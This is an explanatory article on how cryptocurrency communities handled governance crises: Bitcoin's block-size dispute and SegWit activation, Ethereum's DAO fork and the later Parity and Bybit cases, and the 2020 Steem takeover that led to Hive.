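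The developers also prepared for the next emergency. They checked who held the alert keys, made sure the holders could reach one another and covered enough time zones, and scheduled weekly test alerts on a practice network. To address the original flaw, they released version 0.8.1, which temporarily kept blocks small enough for the older software, and gave everyone until 15 May to upgrade. Miners did not produce a block that unpatched computers rejected until 16 August 2013, so users had months to prepare.

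### 2015 to 2017: the block-size dispute

Nakamoto had limited blocks to one megabyte, which allowed at most seven transactions a second. As demand grew, users had to pay several dollars to get a transaction through quickly. *Making Bitcoin work better*, a press article from the time, describes larger blocks and denser packing of transactions as two apparent solutions.

People who wanted larger blocks, including many businesses and miners, saw Bitcoin mainly as a way to pay and feared that high fees would drive customers away. Their opponents worried that larger blocks would make it more expensive to run a computer that checks the whole ledger, leaving the checking to a few companies. They also distrusted hard forks, because these require everyone to update. Many preferred Segregated Witness, or SegWit, a soft fork that makes room for more transactions by moving signatures into a part of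 the block that older software does not count towards the limit.

In 2015, Andresen and another developer, Mike Hearn, released Bitcoin XT, a version of the software that would raise the limit if 75% of recent blocks supported it. The investor Fred Wilson wrote in AVC's *The Bitcoin XT Fork* that miners would "ultimately decide" whether it worked. XT never reached its threshold.

Miners also appeared to control whether SegWit activated. They signalled support by marking their blocks, and activation required marks on 1,916 of the 2,016 blocks in a roughly two-week period, or 95%. Miners producing just over 5% of the blocks could therefore prevent activation. According to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)*, only about 30% of blocks carried the mark in May and early June 2017.

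In March 2017, a developer using the name Shaolin Fry (2017) proposed BIP 148 in *Mandatory activation of segwit deployment*, as a way to activate SegWit without waiting for miners to agree. From 1 August, users' computers would reject every block without the SegWit mark. Every block on the chain they accepted would then carry the mark, so SegWit would pass the 95% threshold on that chain. Bitcoin Magazine explained that miners would have to comply if most of the Bitcoin economy enforced the rule, since exchanges and merchants would refuse coins from unmarked blocks.

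The threat was stronger than its number of supporters suggests, because the rule was a soft fork. If the BIP 148 chain became the longer one, ordinary Bitcoin computers would switch to it and discard everything on their own chain since the split, while BIP 148 computers would never switch the other way. Alphonse Pace, a supporter, told CoinDesk (2017) that either the chain would split on 1 August or SegWit would activate.

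But the plan could have failed badly. If its supporters had 10% of the computing power, they would have produced about 1,500 blocks between 1 August and 15 November, when the SegWit proposal expired. That is less than one counting period, so they would have split the network without activating SegWit. Many developers who wanted SegWit disliked the method. In *BIP 148 support* (2017), a developer called morcos objected to adding it to Bitcoin Core, the software most people ran, because it clearly lacked widespread consensus.

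Meanwhile, companies and miners had agreed on a plan called SegWit2x. Under their New York Agreement of May 2017, they would activate SegWit and then double the block limit to two megabytes through a hard fork. The signatories said they had more than 80% of the computing power behind them. In July, miners adopted BIP 91, a rule that needed only 80% support to take effect and then required them to reject blocks without the SegWit mark. They began enforcing it on 23 July, nine days before the users' deadline, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. BIP 148 never caused a split, because by 1 August every block on the main chain already carried the mark.

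A different split happened that day, when some supporters of larger blocks started Bitcoin Cash. It copied Bitcoin's history, left out SegWit and raised the block size limit to eight megabytes. Its founders preferred their rules strongly enough to accept a smaller network, like the dissenters in the ten-operator example when *b* is large. Bitcoin Cash survived, but its coins have traded at a fraction of bitcoin's price.

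SegWit2x's organisers had planned to carry out the second half of the New York Agreement, the larger block limit, on about 16 November. On 8 November Mike Belshe, head of the wallet company BitGo, called it off in an email reported in Bitcoin Magazine's *NO2X*. He still wanted larger blocks but thought keeping the community together mattered more, and he admitted that the organisers had not built enough consensus. Garzik, who had reported the 2010 bug, was among the five others who signed the email.

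### Who prevailed

| Group | Power on paper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | Could block SegWit by leaving the mark off just over 5% of blocks | Activated SegWit, which many had resisted |
| Companies in the New York Agreement | Served many of Bitcoin's customers and had most miners on their side | Got SegWit but not the two-megabyte limit |
| Bitcoin Core developers | Wrote the main software but could not make anyone install it | Got SegWit and avoided a hard fork |
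| BIP 148 supporters | Could reject blocks only on their own computers | Got SegWit before they had to carry out their threat |
| Founders of Bitcoin Cash | Could copy the ledger and leave | Got larger blocks on a smaller network |

SegWit's activation can be read as a victory for users, because miners had withheld their support for months and then gave it just before the deadline that users had set. But the New York Agreement was also pushing miners to activate SegWit at the time. Belshe credited SegWit2x with breaking the deadlock, in a passage that Carvalho (2017) quotes in *Segwit2x Final Steps*, while CryptoCoinsNews called the agreement's role debatable. The activation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

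The failure of SegWit2x is better evidence because the two sides wanted different things. The organisers gave up even though they started with most of the computing power. Opposition from users, developers and exchanges all mattered. Bitcoin Core's developers refused to adopt the change, and the exchange Bitfinex announced that it would keep the Bitcoin name and ticker symbol for the existing chain even if SegWit2x attracted more miners. Miners who switched would have risked earning a coin that sold for much less. The episode supports the limited conclusion that miners could not force a new version of Bitcoin on the people who bought and traded it.

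This does not show that users can impose a change on miners. In August 2026, Dashjr and other supporters of BIP-110, a proposal to restrict non-payment data in transactions, also tried rejecting blocks from miners who did not signal support. The Defiant reported that their fork stalled at two blocks as its only miner quit. Jameson Lopp, a Bitcoin engineer, had predicted that the mining pool Ocean would probably be alone on the new chain, with about 1% of the computing power. BIP 148 had a much better start because its supporters were demanding an upgrade that most of the network's computers could already run and that many businesses also wanted.

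### Why the repairs took hours and the dispute took years

Some of the same people were involved in the 2013 repair and the later dispute, so lack of skill does not explain the difference. In 2013, Andresen, Garzik and Dashjr agreed on a remedy within 40 minutes. Two years later Andresen was promoting a rival version of the software, and by 2017 Garzik was working on SegWit2x while Dashjr backed BIP 148.

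Narayanan, writing during the block-size dispute, points out that it had no technically correct answer and that the parties had different goals. Users also had no agreed place to argue about block size, and they trusted nobody to make economic decisions for them. In 2013, everyone had known where to hold the discussion, and users had trusted the developers to judge a software fault.

The number of people who had to act also mattered. In 2013 two mining pools could shift the majority, and both earlier repairs produced a chain that existing software would accept, so users who did nothing ended up on it. SegWit2x would have left those users on the old chain. Its organisers allowed about six months for the change, less time than most Bitcoin computers take to update. They also needed the consent of people who expected to lose from larger blocks, and Bitcoin's present dispute over old coins involves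 the same difficulty.

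## Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft in 2016

On 20 July 2016, most of Ethereum's miners adopted software that moved stolen money from a thief to a place where its owners could collect it. The thief had taken it from a fund called The DAO 33 days earlier, but the fund's rules had kept the thief from spending any of it. Nearly everyone had wanted Bitcoin's repairs of 2010 and 2013, but many people objected to this one on principle, and some of them kept the original ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's community has since turned down at least two large requests for similar help.

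### The fund and the bug

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. People sent it ether, Ethereum's coin, got tokens in return and voted on which projects to finance. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, held the money and paid it out. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*, a history by the exchange's research team, says the fund raised about 11.5 million ether by 25 May 2016. That was worth about $150 million, and was roughly 14% of all the ether in existence. Slock.it, a German start-up that hoped the fund would finance its smart locks, wrote the code.

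Investors who disagreed with the majority could "split" from the fund and take their share into a new one, called a child DAO. The flaw was that the contract sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can trigger code in that contract, and the attacker's code requested the same payout again before the balance was reduced. For example, an attacker entitled to 100 ether who nests 20 requests inside one another collects 2,000, because the balance is still 100 at every check. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares this to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account.

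Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues had published a warning in May asking people to stop using the fund. According to the security company WithSecure (2016), one of the fund's creators wrote shortly before the theft that this type of bug did not put The DAO at risk. Junion (2021) writes in *The DAO hack* that four days before the theft, Slock.it fixed the bug for the next version by swapping two lines. The fix did not protect investors because nobody could edit the contract that already held their money.

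But the thief could not spend the ether at once. Nobody could propose a payment from a new child DAO for its first 27 days, and a proposal then took another two weeks. Junion puts the total at 41 days, which gave everyone else until about 28 July to respond.

### From the theft to the fork

At about 3 p.m. in Shanghai on 17 June, a message from a community member led Buterin to check The DAO's balance, which had fallen from 11.7 million ether to about 9 million. Shin (2022), in *'Will ETH Survive?'*, describes the group chats that followed between developers and exchanges. A member of Ethereum's communications team asked all exchanges to pause trading in ether, and another participant called for a rollback, citing Bitcoin's repair of 2013. The exchange operators disliked the idea. Philip Potter of Bitfinex said the problem was with The DAO, not with ether, and Tristan D'Agosta of Poloniex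 thought an unreliable blockchain would alarm the market more than a theft would. The comparison with Bitcoin was also weak, because Bitcoin's chain had split by accident, whereas Ethereum was working normally.

The draining stopped after about six hours, for reasons nobody understood, with some 3.6 million ether gone. That same day, Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, proposed a freeze and ruled out a rollback. The freeze would be a soft fork in which miners refused any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs.

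The other 8 million ether was still in the fund, and anyone who understood the bug could take it. Alex Van de Sande, an Ethereum developer, and several others decided to take it first and give it back. Their first attempt, on 17 June, failed when his internet connection in Rio de Janeiro went down half an hour before the chance expired. On 21 June another attacker began to drain the fund slowly, and the group, which called itself Robin Hood, tried again. Large investors donated six million tokens to the group, because a bigger holding let it withdraw more ether with each request. BitMEX estimates that the group rescued about 8.1 million ether, while Junion puts the figure at 7.2 million. The group could have used the same bug to go after the first thief's 3.6 million, but the thief could have retaliated in the same way, and BitMEX points out that the two sides might then have kept the money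 in limbo forever.

Developers released the soft fork on 24 June. Miners were to vote on it by adjusting the limit on how much computation each Ethereum block may contain (Szilágyi, 2016, *DAO Wars*). Supporters would lower the limit from 4.7 million units. If it was at 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days later, every miner with the new software would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted no. Miners who did not update counted as opponents.

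On 28 June, two days before the freeze was due to start, Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog on computer security, described a flaw in it. Users pay miners a fee for every step of computation. Under the soft fork, miners would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the frozen money, and if it did, they would have to discard it and lose the fee. By sending enough long calculations that ended with a call to the frozen fund, an attacker could make miners work unpaid and leave most blocks empty. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem on the Ethereum Foundation's blog and suggested that miners vote against the freeze until someone had a better solution. Waiting seemed safe because, as far as the developers knew, nobody could withdraw the stolen money before 14 July.

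That left Ethereum with two choices, a hard fork or doing nothing. Hacking Distributed estimated that without a fork, The DAO's investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money.

On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) published the plan for a hard fork in *To fork or not to fork*. The Foundation would choose the default setting in Geth, the main Ethereum software, based on a vote on Carbonvote, a website where people voted with their ether. It would count the votes at block 1,894,000, 26,000 blocks before the fork. At about 14 seconds a block, this gave operators roughly four days to install the updated software. The vote favoured the fork, so operators who updated Geth joined it unless they changed the setting, while those who did not update stayed on the old chain.

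### A change of balances

At block 1,920,000 on 20 July, the new software moved about 12 million ether from a list of more than a hundred accounts into a refund contract. The list covered The DAO and its child DAOs, including those holding the stolen ether and the ether that Robin Hood had rescued. Investors could then exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. When Buterin announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), the contract had paid out about 4.5 million ether.

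The fork reversed the theft but left the thief's transactions in Ethereum's ledger, where anyone can still look them up. In *EIP-779*, the official record of the fork, Detrio (2017) calls it an "irregular state change" and notes that Ethereum's general rules stayed the same. Press and academic accounts often describe the fork incorrectly. In *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, for instance, Morris (2016) called it a full rollback of the thief's transactions.

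Returning Ethereum to its state on 17 June would have erased 33 days of payments, including those of people who had nothing to do with The DAO. The targeted change left those payments in place, but it was possible only because the stolen ether was still untouched in known accounts. In the terms used for other cases, the recoverable share was 1. BitMEX found that by November 2017 investors had collected 97.3% of the ether owed to them.

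### Who supported the fork

Blemus and Guégan (2019), in *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance*, report that the July 2016 coin vote was 87.28% in favour. Buterin estimated that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain just after the fork that month. *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) gives 85% as the result of the vote. The vote and miner figures are easy to mix up, but their similarity is a coincidence, since the vote counted coins and the estimate concerned miners.

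Turnout was also low. Buterin (2017), in *Notes on Blockchain Governance*, put it at 4.5%, so the coins behind the fork were about 3.9% of all ether. Opponents could have reversed the result with another 3.4%, less than the thief had taken. Buterin wrote that low turnout makes a vote seem less legitimate and lets someone with a small share of the coins swing it.

The miners' figure is weak evidence of what miners wanted, because a miner earns nothing on a chain that everyone else abandons. When the mining pool Ethpool polled its members, 65% of the vote went against supporting the fork, while at its sister pool, Ethermine, 75% was in favour. Ethpool supported the fork anyway, explaining that all the other major pools were going to and that it would not risk its members' income. It behaved like the operators in the ten-operator example who prefer the original chain but expect the others to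 leave it.

Buterin told IBTimes UK (*Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*) that the decision was democratic and did not come from the Foundation. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes a rapid emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by going along with it. The second description fits the events better. Developers wrote the options, picked the voting website and set the deadline, and a vote representing 4.5% of the coins decided the default for everyone who updated without changing the settings. But the developers could not have completed the fork alone, and they knew the miners might refuse.

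### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people working on the rescue had ties to the fund. The DAO had "curators", outsiders who were supposed to handle disputes and emergencies. BitMEX lists Buterin, Van de Sande and several other Ethereum developers among them. It lists Christian Reitwießner and Gavin Wood, an Ethereum co-founder, both as curators and as people involved in Slock.it, although Wood had resigned as a curator before the theft.

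Charles Hoskinson, who had run the Ethereum project until he left in a dispute in 2014, told CoinDesk (*Ex-Ethereum CEO*, 2016) that the Foundation and its officers should have stayed out of the matter. "They picked winners and put themselves in a situation to benefit from it," he said. He wasn't neutral, since by then he ran another blockchain company. BitMEX's *Vitalik The Hedge Fund Manager*, an opinion post, went further and said that Buterin had traded DAO tokens and that his holdings had very likely clouded his judgement, but BitMEX admitted that it did not know how many he held when the theft happened.

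These conflicts of interest don't show that anyone backed the fork for money. Every owner of ether also had a reason to want the anonymous thief stopped, because the thief held about 5% of all ether and could have crashed the price by selling it. But the conflicts made the decision harder to defend, because investors in The DAO could vote for their own refund with any other ether they owned, and no independent body checked who stood to gain.

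### Ethereum Classic

*Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) describes the miners and users who refused the fork as outraged. They kept mining the original chain, where the thief still had the money. Ether's owners now had coins on both chains, but those on the original chain were useful only if somebody would buy them. Poloniex listed them on 23 July, three days after the fork, and other exchanges followed. BitMEX reports that their price reached a third of that of ether on the new chain. Miners could now sell what they earned on the original chain, so they had a reason to stay there.

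At first after the split, a payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so a person who sent someone ether could unintentionally send them the matching classic coins too, and vice versa. Buterin warned about this in his announcement but left users of the old chain to protect themselves.

The money Robin Hood had rescued also existed on the old chain, as about 8.1 million classic coins. A successor group took charge of these coins and on 10 August tried, unannounced, to exchange about 3 million of them for other currencies through the Swiss company Bity. Poloniex froze most of the coins it received. Two days later the group said it would give the classic coins to The DAO's investors after all. Its trades had happened to make a profit of about 700,000 coins, which it added to the refund.

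The thief also profited, because the fork took back the stolen ether only on the new chain and had no effect on the old one, which other people chose to continue. On 6 September the thief moved about 3.6 million Ethereum Classic coins out of the child DAO and donated 1,000 of them to a fund for that chain's developers. In November 2017 BitMEX valued the thief's remaining coins at roughly $60 million, about as much as the original theft.

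Classic's supporters soon disagreed over a fork themselves. *Farewell to Westphalia* recounts that technical problems led to a proposal for a hard fork of Ethereum Classic, and that purists threatened to respond with an "Ethereum Classic Classic". The smaller chain was also easier to attack. In 2020, attackers gained a majority of its computing power three times, according to Osterrieder (2025).

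In September 2016, Morris put the value of all Ethereum Classic coins at $119 million, which made it the sixth-largest cryptocurrency. The chain still runs, but Sirer wrote in April 2026 that its coins were worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum's.

### "Code is law"

Opponents of the fork summed up their objection as "code is law". The DAO had promoted itself on the same idea, so they argued that its investors had agreed to whatever the contract allowed. The day after the theft, someone claiming to be the thief made this argument in a letter. Fortune (2016) quoted the writer's claim to have "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature of the code. Junion reports that the letter's digital signature was invalid, so anyone could have written it.

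Supporters of the fork replied that investors had agreed to the rules as the fund's creators described them in ordinary language, and those rules did not include a payout that repeats until the fund is empty. This argument is persuasive about what investors expected. But if people can appeal to what a contract was supposed to do, somebody has to judge what that was, and many people had come to Ethereum because its contracts were meant to work without a judge.

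Potter raised a second worry on the first day, warning that the consequences would be far-reaching if a government realised it could press a "leaderless" network into a rollback. Buterin's 2017 essay partly answers this. He argues that individuals always hold the final power over a blockchain because they can run whatever software they like, so the code has authority only for as long as people keep running it. A government would therefore have to win over a great many of them. Buterin accepts that people's ability to change a ledger doesn't settle when they should, and he wants communities to have strong norms against some kinds of change, including interference with particular applications. He thinks people have to uphold these norms themselves because nobody can write them fully into code.

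Supporters of the fork found the charge of favouritism hardest to answer. Someone who lost 100 ether to the same bug in a small contract would not have got a fork. Supporters more or less conceded this when they argued that The DAO was too big to fail, as governments had said of banks in 2008. Buterin was unapologetic, and said in an interview that the opposing values, "pushed to such extremes, are silly".

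Dissenters were free to leave with all their coins, which people who lose a political vote usually cannot do, but they could not take the name "Ethereum" or most of the developers with them.

### Parity's frozen wallets, 2018

The fork did not make reversals routine. The next large request, to recover ether locked in Parity wallets, failed even though it was easier in several ways. Parity, a company co-founded by Wood, made Ethereum's second most popular software and a type of wallet that needs several people to approve a payment. To save space, hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared contract for their instructions, and Parity had left that contract without an owner. On 6 November 2017, a user calling themselves devops199 became its owner and then deleted it, apparently by accident. The deletion left 587 wallets, holding about 514,000 ether worth some $150 million, unable to pay anything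 out.

In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, proposed EIP-999, a hard fork to put a corrected copy of the shared contract where the old one had been. This would have made the wallets work again without changing who owned any of the coins.

| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity, 2018 | Bybit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether lost | 3.6 million | 514,000 | About 401,000 |
| Share of all ether | About 5% | About 0.5% | About 0.3% |
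| Where it was | Locked in known accounts | Stuck in its owners' wallets | Moving through new accounts |
| Time to act | About six weeks | Unlimited | Hours or days |
| Who would lose from a repair | The thief | Nobody directly | The thief, and anyone who had since received the coins |
| Result | Hard fork | No agreement | No formal proposal |

The technical obstacles were small. All of the frozen ether could again be recovered, and no thief would gain from a delay. But in a coin vote that month, about 55% of the voting ether opposed EIP-999 and 39% supported it, with the rest neutral. Opponents said that Ethereum had worked correctly, that Parity was at fault, and that a second rescue would invite a third. Some feared another split. The conflict of interest was clearer than in 2016, because about 60% of the frozen ether belonged to the Web3 Foundation. Wood had also helped to found the foundation,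 and it was paying Parity to build a new blockchain.

The people who would have had to process such requests were uneasy too. In February 2018 Yoichi Hirai resigned as an editor of Ethereum's improvement proposals during an argument over EIP-867, a proposed standard procedure for recovering lost funds. He feared that handling it might break Japanese law. Parity could have released the repair in its own software and asked users to adopt it, but it said after the vote that it had no intention of splitting the chain, and the ether is still frozen.

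The refusal is good evidence that the 2016 fork did not commit Ethereum to helping later victims, but the reason for it is less clear. The people who refused may have been applying a new principle, or they may have had less at stake. The memory of the split probably made people more cautious, but the sum was also a tenth as large a share of all ether as in 2016, and no deadline forced a decision.

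### The Bybit theft, 2025

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 401,000 ether and some related tokens, worth about $1.5 billion in total, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had tampered with the website that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff signed away control of a wallet while believing they were approving a routine payment. Ethereum's software accepted the transaction because it was correctly signed.

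Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin to roll back the chain. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers at the Foundation, explained why this would not work. The DAO's thief had been unable to move the stolen ether for weeks, but Bybit's thieves were already moving theirs from account to account. Developers would have had to prepare a targeted change of balances in public, while the thieves watched, and the list of accounts would have been out of date by the time operators had installed the software.

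A true rewind would have recovered all the coins, but it would have caused enormous disruption. By 2025, Ethereum carried loans, exchanges and links to other blockchains that barely existed in 2016. Erasing even a day of transactions would have cancelled thousands of unrelated trades without returning the dollars or bitcoins that people had paid elsewhere in exchange. Validators would also have had to override their software's rule against undoing finalized blocks.

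The political case for a rollback was also weak. Ethereum had not malfunctioned, the stolen ether was about 0.3% of all ether, and Bybit said within three days that it had replaced its customers' money through loans and purchases. Nobody submitted a formal proposal, so no vote was held.

On 4 March, eleven days after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that the thieves had converted 83% of the ether into bitcoin, most of it through THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains. A fork that followed the 2016 timetable would have taken effect on 26 March.

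## Steem and Hive, 2020: leaving a blockchain after a takeover

On 2 March 2020, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun replaced all 20 elected operators of Steem, a blockchain for social media, in less than an hour. He did it by vote, using the founding company's coins, which he had bought, and the support of three exchanges, which voted with coins that mostly belonged to their customers. The takeover involved no break-in, and the election software counted the votes correctly. The former operators tried for two weeks to win their seats back, then left and launched Hive, a copy of Steem without Sun's coins, on 20 March. The thief had no say when Ethereum reversed the DAO theft in 2016, but reversing the takeover on Steem would have required approval from operators Sun controlled.

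### How Steem elected its operators

The Steem blockchain launched in 2016. Its main application, Steemit, worked like the discussion site Reddit but paid authors in coins when readers voted for their posts. More than a million people joined. The chain could add a block every three seconds because only a small elected committee produced the blocks.

In *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, Li, Palanisamy and colleagues describe Steem's rules. Holders lock up coins to get voting power, and each may vote for up to 30 candidates. The 20 candidates with the most support become block producers, called witnesses, and a 21st seat rotates among the runners-up. Changing the rules requires approval from 17 producers. Locking coins takes seconds, but the owner gets them back in 13 weekly instalments.

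Each of a voter's 30 votes carries the full weight of their coins, so a holder of 10 million coins can give 10 million votes to each of 30 candidates. A united group slightly larger than its rivals can therefore take every seat. Voters used only about half of all coins in these elections, so anyone who could gain control of idle coins had a large reserve of votes.

Steem's founders, Ned Scott and Dan Larimer, had started the chain before their own developers expected it and mined about 80% of the early coins. By 2020 their company, Steemit, still had roughly 74 million coins, or a fifth of the supply. Other users put up with this because the company had promised not to vote with the coins and to use them to develop Steem and bring in new users. A producer listed these promises in *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta*, but nobody had written them into the software.

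In *The Case For the Temporary Soft Fork*, the backup producer pfunk (2020) worked out what would happen if the company broke the first promise. The company's three main accounts held 65 million coins, while the most popular producer had the support of 45.4 million. The company could therefore push that producer down to 31st place by voting for 30 candidates of its own.

### The sale and the freeze

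On 14 February 2020, Steemit announced a partnership with Tron, Sun's blockchain, but Scott had actually sold Sun the company, reportedly for just under $8 million. The announcement mentioned moving Steem's coin to Tron, which would have made the old chain redundant. Sun seemed to back away from this in a video call the next day, but Tron kept promoting the move in its publicity. Sun had said the Tron Foundation took no part in Tron's elections, but that month Tron users complained that it had voted with its own reserve of coins, and pfunk thought Steem could expect the same treatment.

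The producers planned their response in a private chat group. At 22:00 UTC on 23 February, nine days after the announcement, most of them adopted a soft fork that restricted Steemit's accounts, according to the *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020). Nineteen of the top 20 took part. The fork stopped five accounts from voting and from transferring or unlocking coins. In the *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* (2020), the producers called the freeze temporary and reversible, but they set no end date, and one reader replied that it might as well be permanent.

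The one holdout, a producer called timcliff (2020), explained in *Statement* that he had run a milder version of the freeze, which stopped the accounts from voting but let them move their coins. The others feared that Sun would move the coins to new accounts and vote with those. About 60 million coins were locked, so Sun could have withdrawn about 4.6 million a week, or 28 million in six weeks, plus 5 million that were not locked. The milder freeze would have given the producers several weeks to prepare, and Sun could not have complained that they had taken his property.

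Neither version would have stopped Sun's next move, because he used other people's coins. In public he was friendly, and in his *Open Letter To Steem Community* (2020) he invited the top 50 producers to a meeting planned for 6 March.

### The takeover of 2 March

Sun asked the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex for help. He had a stake in Poloniex. A Huobi executive later said that Sun had warned of attackers who had frozen funds on the network, without mentioning that the funds were his. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved what he thought was a routine upgrade. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?* (2020), the three exchanges locked up more than 42 million coins and let a single account, dev365, vote with them. Dan Hensley, one of Steem's largest holders, had almost a million coins at Binance and found that the exchange had used them against the producers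 he supported.

*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the election from Steem's records. All 20 producers lost their seats within an hour, and their replacements immediately lifted the freeze. Steemit's 65 million coins could then be used to vote too. Together with the exchanges' 42 million, they gave Sun's candidates about 107 million, more than twice what the most popular producer had before.

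Li and colleagues also searched for voters who had been inactive for at least a year and then returned to vote for a combination of candidates that nobody had chosen before. They found nine on the day of the takeover. Eight of them, including the three exchanges and three of the accounts that the producers had frozen, voted identically through the same account. Everyone knew who owned these accounts and roughly how much they held, but most people had assumed that exchanges would stay neutral. A producer called roelandp wrote in a comment on the new owners' announcement that he and his colleagues had considered the exchanges when they designed the freeze, but could not believe the exchanges would get involved.

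Buterin called the takeover a "de facto bribe attack". Customers get convenience from leaving coins at an exchange, and the exchange gets their votes. The Block reported in *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) that Huobi and Binance denied taking bribes. Buterin's point holds even if they took none, since the exchanges could vote with the coins whether or not anybody paid them. A customer who lost faith in Steem could sell, but an exchange that voted badly with customers' coins lost little of its own money.

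A different way of counting votes would have made the takeover harder. Li and colleagues suggest reducing the number of votes each holder can cast, possibly to one. Suppose each coin could support only one candidate, and the defenders had 45.4 million coins against Sun's 107 million. If the defenders had divided their coins equally among six candidates, each would have had about 7.6 million. Sun would have needed more than 113 million coins to win a fifteenth seat, so he would have won 14, three short of the 17 required to change the rules. Sun's own blockchain, Tron, already made voters divide their coins among candidates.

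Producers on EOSIO, a blockchain with almost the same election rules as Steem, fared better in a similar dispute. In December 2021, Block.one, which had launched EOSIO, planned to transfer about 6% of all coins to another company. The producers stopped it from controlling the coins, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. The disputed coins were also a much smaller share of the supply than Steemit's.

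### Two weeks of counter-votes

Steem's users immediately pressured the exchanges, and Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes by the early hours of 3 March. CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* (2020) quotes a statement in which Huobi said it had acted out of caution and in its users' interest. Sun's producers still held all 20 seats because he was now voting with his own coins.

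By about midnight UTC, six of the former producers had won seats back, as pennsif recorded in *The Steem News @ 3 March 2020* (2020). Four were enough to block a rule change, so Sun now lacked the votes to carry out his plan to shorten the 13-week wait for locked coins to between one and three days. More than 30 million coins at Binance and Huobi stayed locked, and the exchanges risked running short if many customers tried to withdraw theirs.

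About 18 producers met Sun and his representatives online on 3 March. His side argued that the purchase contract did not restrict how he used the coins. Sun said he wanted to make money and was not interested in power. Two days later he offered to vote for producers who accepted 11 conditions. By then four of Steemit's nine employees had resigned, and timcliff, who had opposed the full freeze, saw no chance of working with Sun.

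On 8 March each side had 10 of the 20 seats. The next day the former producers were down to eight, although their leading candidate had almost 94 million in support, about twice the highest total before the takeover. Hensley spent $400,000 on coins to vote with, and Steemit's managing director told him that Sun was buying about $60,000 worth a day. Each purchase pushed up the price of the coins. On 16 March Sun received another 2.6 million coins from Binance and regained control. Hensley's side could not find enough coins for sale to match him.

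The number of people on each side had little effect. One of Sun's new producers got into the top 20 with 29 voters, while a rival said he had about 11,000. With one vote per person, the former producers would probably have won easily, but Steem could not check that two accounts belonged to different people.

### Hive

The former producers announced Hive on 17 March, and The Block reported it the next day in *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit* (2020). Hive started at 14:00 UTC on 20 March, 18 days after the takeover and just under 26 days after the freeze. More than 30 developers worked on it. Dan Notestein, a programmer who had helped build Steem, put the cost to him at $500,000.

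Users could log in to Hive with their old passwords and find their old posts. According to *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* (2020), an account with 10 Steem coins would also have 10 Hive coins, and the two balances would be separate from then on. Coins newly locked on Hive could not vote for producers for 30 days. Under that rule, the exchanges' votes of 2 March would not have counted until 1 April, giving the producers a month to respond.

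Steemit's old holdings received no Hive coins. Hive's founders also left out people who had "actively contributed to (and publicly declared support for)" centralising Steem. The announcement did not name the excluded accounts, though readers repeatedly asked for a list. When the code appeared, members of Steem's Korean community, many of whom had supported Sun's producers, found that they were on the list. One Korean producer said that people who had voted for at least two of Sun's candidates had missed out on about 4 million Hive coins.

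In the following weeks, Hive's coins reached a total value of $234 million, about three times that of Steem's. This was unusual for a breakaway chain. Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum Classic both ended up worth much less than the chains they split from. Hive had an advantage over them because many experienced operators and developers moved together, and users did not have to rebuild their accounts. But Hive's coins were still worth far less than the $1.9 billion Steem's had been worth at their peak, so the community had not recovered its losses.

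### Who moved

Account numbers are a poor measure of migration because Hive copied nearly all of Steem's accounts, so researchers have to look at what people did afterwards. Li and colleagues analysed almost 42 million blocks from before the split and more than 10 million from each chain in the year after it. None of the 27 producers who had dominated Steem before the takeover was still producing blocks there two months later. On Hive, 25 of the 27 kept producing blocks, and 17 of them produced as many as before. Most of the largest voters also left Steem within two months.

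To measure how widely power was spread, Li and colleagues credited each block to the voters who had elected its producer, in proportion to their coins. They then counted the fewest voters who together accounted for half the blocks:

| Time | Steem | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 49 | – |
| Around the takeover on 2 March | 2 | – |
| Just before the split | 14 | – |
| Just after the split | 5 | 29 |

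The gap between the chains was still large a year later, and Hive had not returned to Steem's level before the takeover. These figures count accounts, so they probably overstate how many people were making independent decisions. Among the 100 largest voters, Li and colleagues found six groups whose members had changed their votes simultaneously at least ten times. On a second measure, how evenly power was divided among the 100 largest voters, the chains differed little after about five months.

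Steem also ran slightly less reliably than Hive under its new producers. Between the split and the end of March 2021, it added 136,544 fewer blocks than Hive, or about 360 a day out of a possible 28,800. This suggests that its producers missed their turns more often.

Not all ordinary users followed the producers. Ba, Zignani and Gaito (2022), in *The role of groups in a user migration*, mapped who interacted with whom, both socially and through payments. Groups on the margins of the network were more likely to leave, while people in tightly connected groups that paid one another were more likely to stay. This makes sense if users worry about losing contact with one another, since those on the margins have less to lose and trading partners need to move together. But the pattern does not prove that payments kept people on Steem, because users who traded a lot may also have differed in other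 ways.

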